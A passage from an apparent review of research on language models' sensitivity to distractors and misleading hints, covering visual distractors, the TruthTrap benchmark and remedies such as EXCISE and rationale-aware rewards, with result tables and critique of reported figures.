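The original Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points of accuracy, and all five of its reasoning versions lost more, between 8.1 and 12.8 points. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL lost 4.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the non-thinking version, a difference of about 14 images. When the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the same images instead, the reasoning models did about as well as the originals, so trouble seeing the image probably doesn't explain their extra losses. GPT-5 lost only 3.6 points, so strong reasoning models aren't necessarily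 more distractible than weaker models of other kinds.

Most of the reasoning models mentioned distractors more often overall, probably partly because they write more and so have more chances to mention anything in the image. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the thinking version of Qwen3-VL mentioned distractors slightly less often than the ordinary version in right answers and much more often in wrong ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models treat the distractor as evidence and build their reasoning on it.

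The figures don't fully establish this, because a model that can't solve a problem may discuss everything it sees. The researchers also report that reasoning models more often both mention the distractor and answer wrongly, but this measure rises whenever a model makes more mistakes of any kind. R1-OneVision, for example, got 28% of the original images wrong without any added distractor.

### Hints that are true but misleading

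*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which country the Iranian writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife was from. He married a Swiss student in 1914 and a German student in 1931. The question supplies only the fact about the second marriage, which makes "Germany" more tempting than the correct answer, "Switzerland".

The benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, each in Farsi and English. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted them from Wikipedia pages, and two native Farsi speakers checked and revised the questions, answers and hints. Models answered each question under three conditions: with no added text, with an explanation that gives the answer, and with the misleading hint. They could return only the number of an option, so they could not reason in writing.

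| Model | English, no hint | English, with hint | Chose the hinted option (English) | Farsi, no hint | Farsi, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.3% | 24.5% | 67.7% | 62.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 44.0% | 41.6% | 44.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 26.4% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 17.0% | 77.4% | 57.9% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 46.7% | 21.9% | 66.1% | 42.4% | 17.7% |
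| Gemma 3 27B | 45.9% | 19.1% | 67.0% | 49.9% | 22.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44.6% | 18.8% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 18.0% |
| Command R7B | 36.5% | 15.6% | 71.3% | 35.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 15.5% | 70.3% | 41.3% | 13.4% |

On average, the hint lowered accuracy by about 25 points. With the explanation, it was about 97%. GPT-4o's Farsi score without a hint is doubtful, because both published figures for that test are identical to those for English with a hint. One of them, 41.6%, is the share of answers that match the hint, which is implausibly high for a model that hasn't seen the hint.

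The cooperative-reader defence is stronger here than for search results. The prompt introduces the hint with "Here is a piece of information", which suggests it will help. A person who doesn't know the answer would reasonably choose the option the hint supports. Shafiei and colleagues reply that users may paste in text from a reliable source without realizing the text is incomplete. That is a good reason to measure the effect, but following the hint is still reasonable.

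A rough calculation shows how much of the loss this defence can cover. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among the four options otherwise:

accuracy without a hint = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

Claude's accuracy of 58.3% in English implies that it knew about 44% of the answers. If it had followed the hint only when it didn't know the answer, its accuracy with the hint would have been about 44%, but it was 24.5%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 43%, almost exactly its accuracy with the hint. These figures are approximate because knowledge comes in degrees, but they suggest that GPT-4o mostly used hints to fill gaps in its knowledge, while Claude often followed them on questions it would otherwise have got right.

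### Which remedies work on unfamiliar distractors

Documents and tool results can contain almost anything, so a remedy that works only on the kind of distractor it was built for will be of limited use. Such a remedy can also raise scores without teaching a model to ignore irrelevant material. Hong and colleagues switched off some attention heads that earlier research had linked to distraction. This raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% on medical questions with an added sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. But when the sentence pointed to the correct answer, switching off the heads lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models were avoiding whatever answer the sentence suggested rather than ignoring the sentence.

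Lee and colleagues tried to train models to find the useful information among distractors. Some of their training prompts include a hint that helps with the question without giving the answer. The model has to copy or paraphrase useful information into a marked section of its reasoning, and a second model checks whether that section matches the known useful information. The model earns a "rationale-aware reward" for a match and another reward for a correct final answer.

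They compared this method with a better prompt, ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The table gives plain averages over the 11 datasets with hard negatives.

| Model | Untrained | Better prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4% | 35.5% | 25.2% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
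| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | 26.8% | 33.2% | 34.7% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3% | 50.9% | 33.7% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both Qwen models perform much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and the rationale-aware reward added another 2 to 3 points. The paper's most striking gain, a 55% rise for Qwen3-4B with random documents, is based on an average of 55.5% that doesn't match the 11 scores it summarizes. The harmonic mean of those scores is 44.6%, a rise of about 25%.

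The training data came from different sources than the test data but contained the same three kinds of distractor. The results therefore don't show whether the method works when a model faces kinds of distractor absent from its training, and neither do the results of training on GSM-DC. DAGGER, the method tested on Bangla problems, provides better evidence because it helped without any added distractors in training.

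Hong and colleagues propose EXCISE, a method that needs no retraining. It blocks the model's attention to each sentence of a case in turn and finds the one that most affects the answer. That sentence could be a distractor or an important symptom, so EXCISE then uses the model's internal representations to check how well the sentence fits the rest of the case. If it fits poorly, EXCISE keeps it blocked.

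The researchers chose the method's settings using their own questions. On those questions, the method raised the accuracy of three models by 17 to 23 points, but it lowered accuracy by about 2 points on questions without distractors. With the same settings, accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points on the questions from Vishwanath and colleagues, which use the same two kinds of distractor. BiasMedQA, whose added sentences are meant to trigger seven cognitive biases, was the more demanding test. Accuracy on it rose by 24.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 12.4 for a medical version of Llama 3, and 5.7 for Llama 3.1 8B.

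For Llama 3.1 8B, having the model rewrite the question without irrelevant material worked slightly better on BiasMedQA, gaining 7.1 points. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, although the similar instruction in GSM-IC had helped a little. EXCISE takes about 18 to 20 times as long as a direct answer and requires access to the model's internal values. The researchers tested it only on multiple-choice medical questions, where each distractor is a single sentence in a short case.
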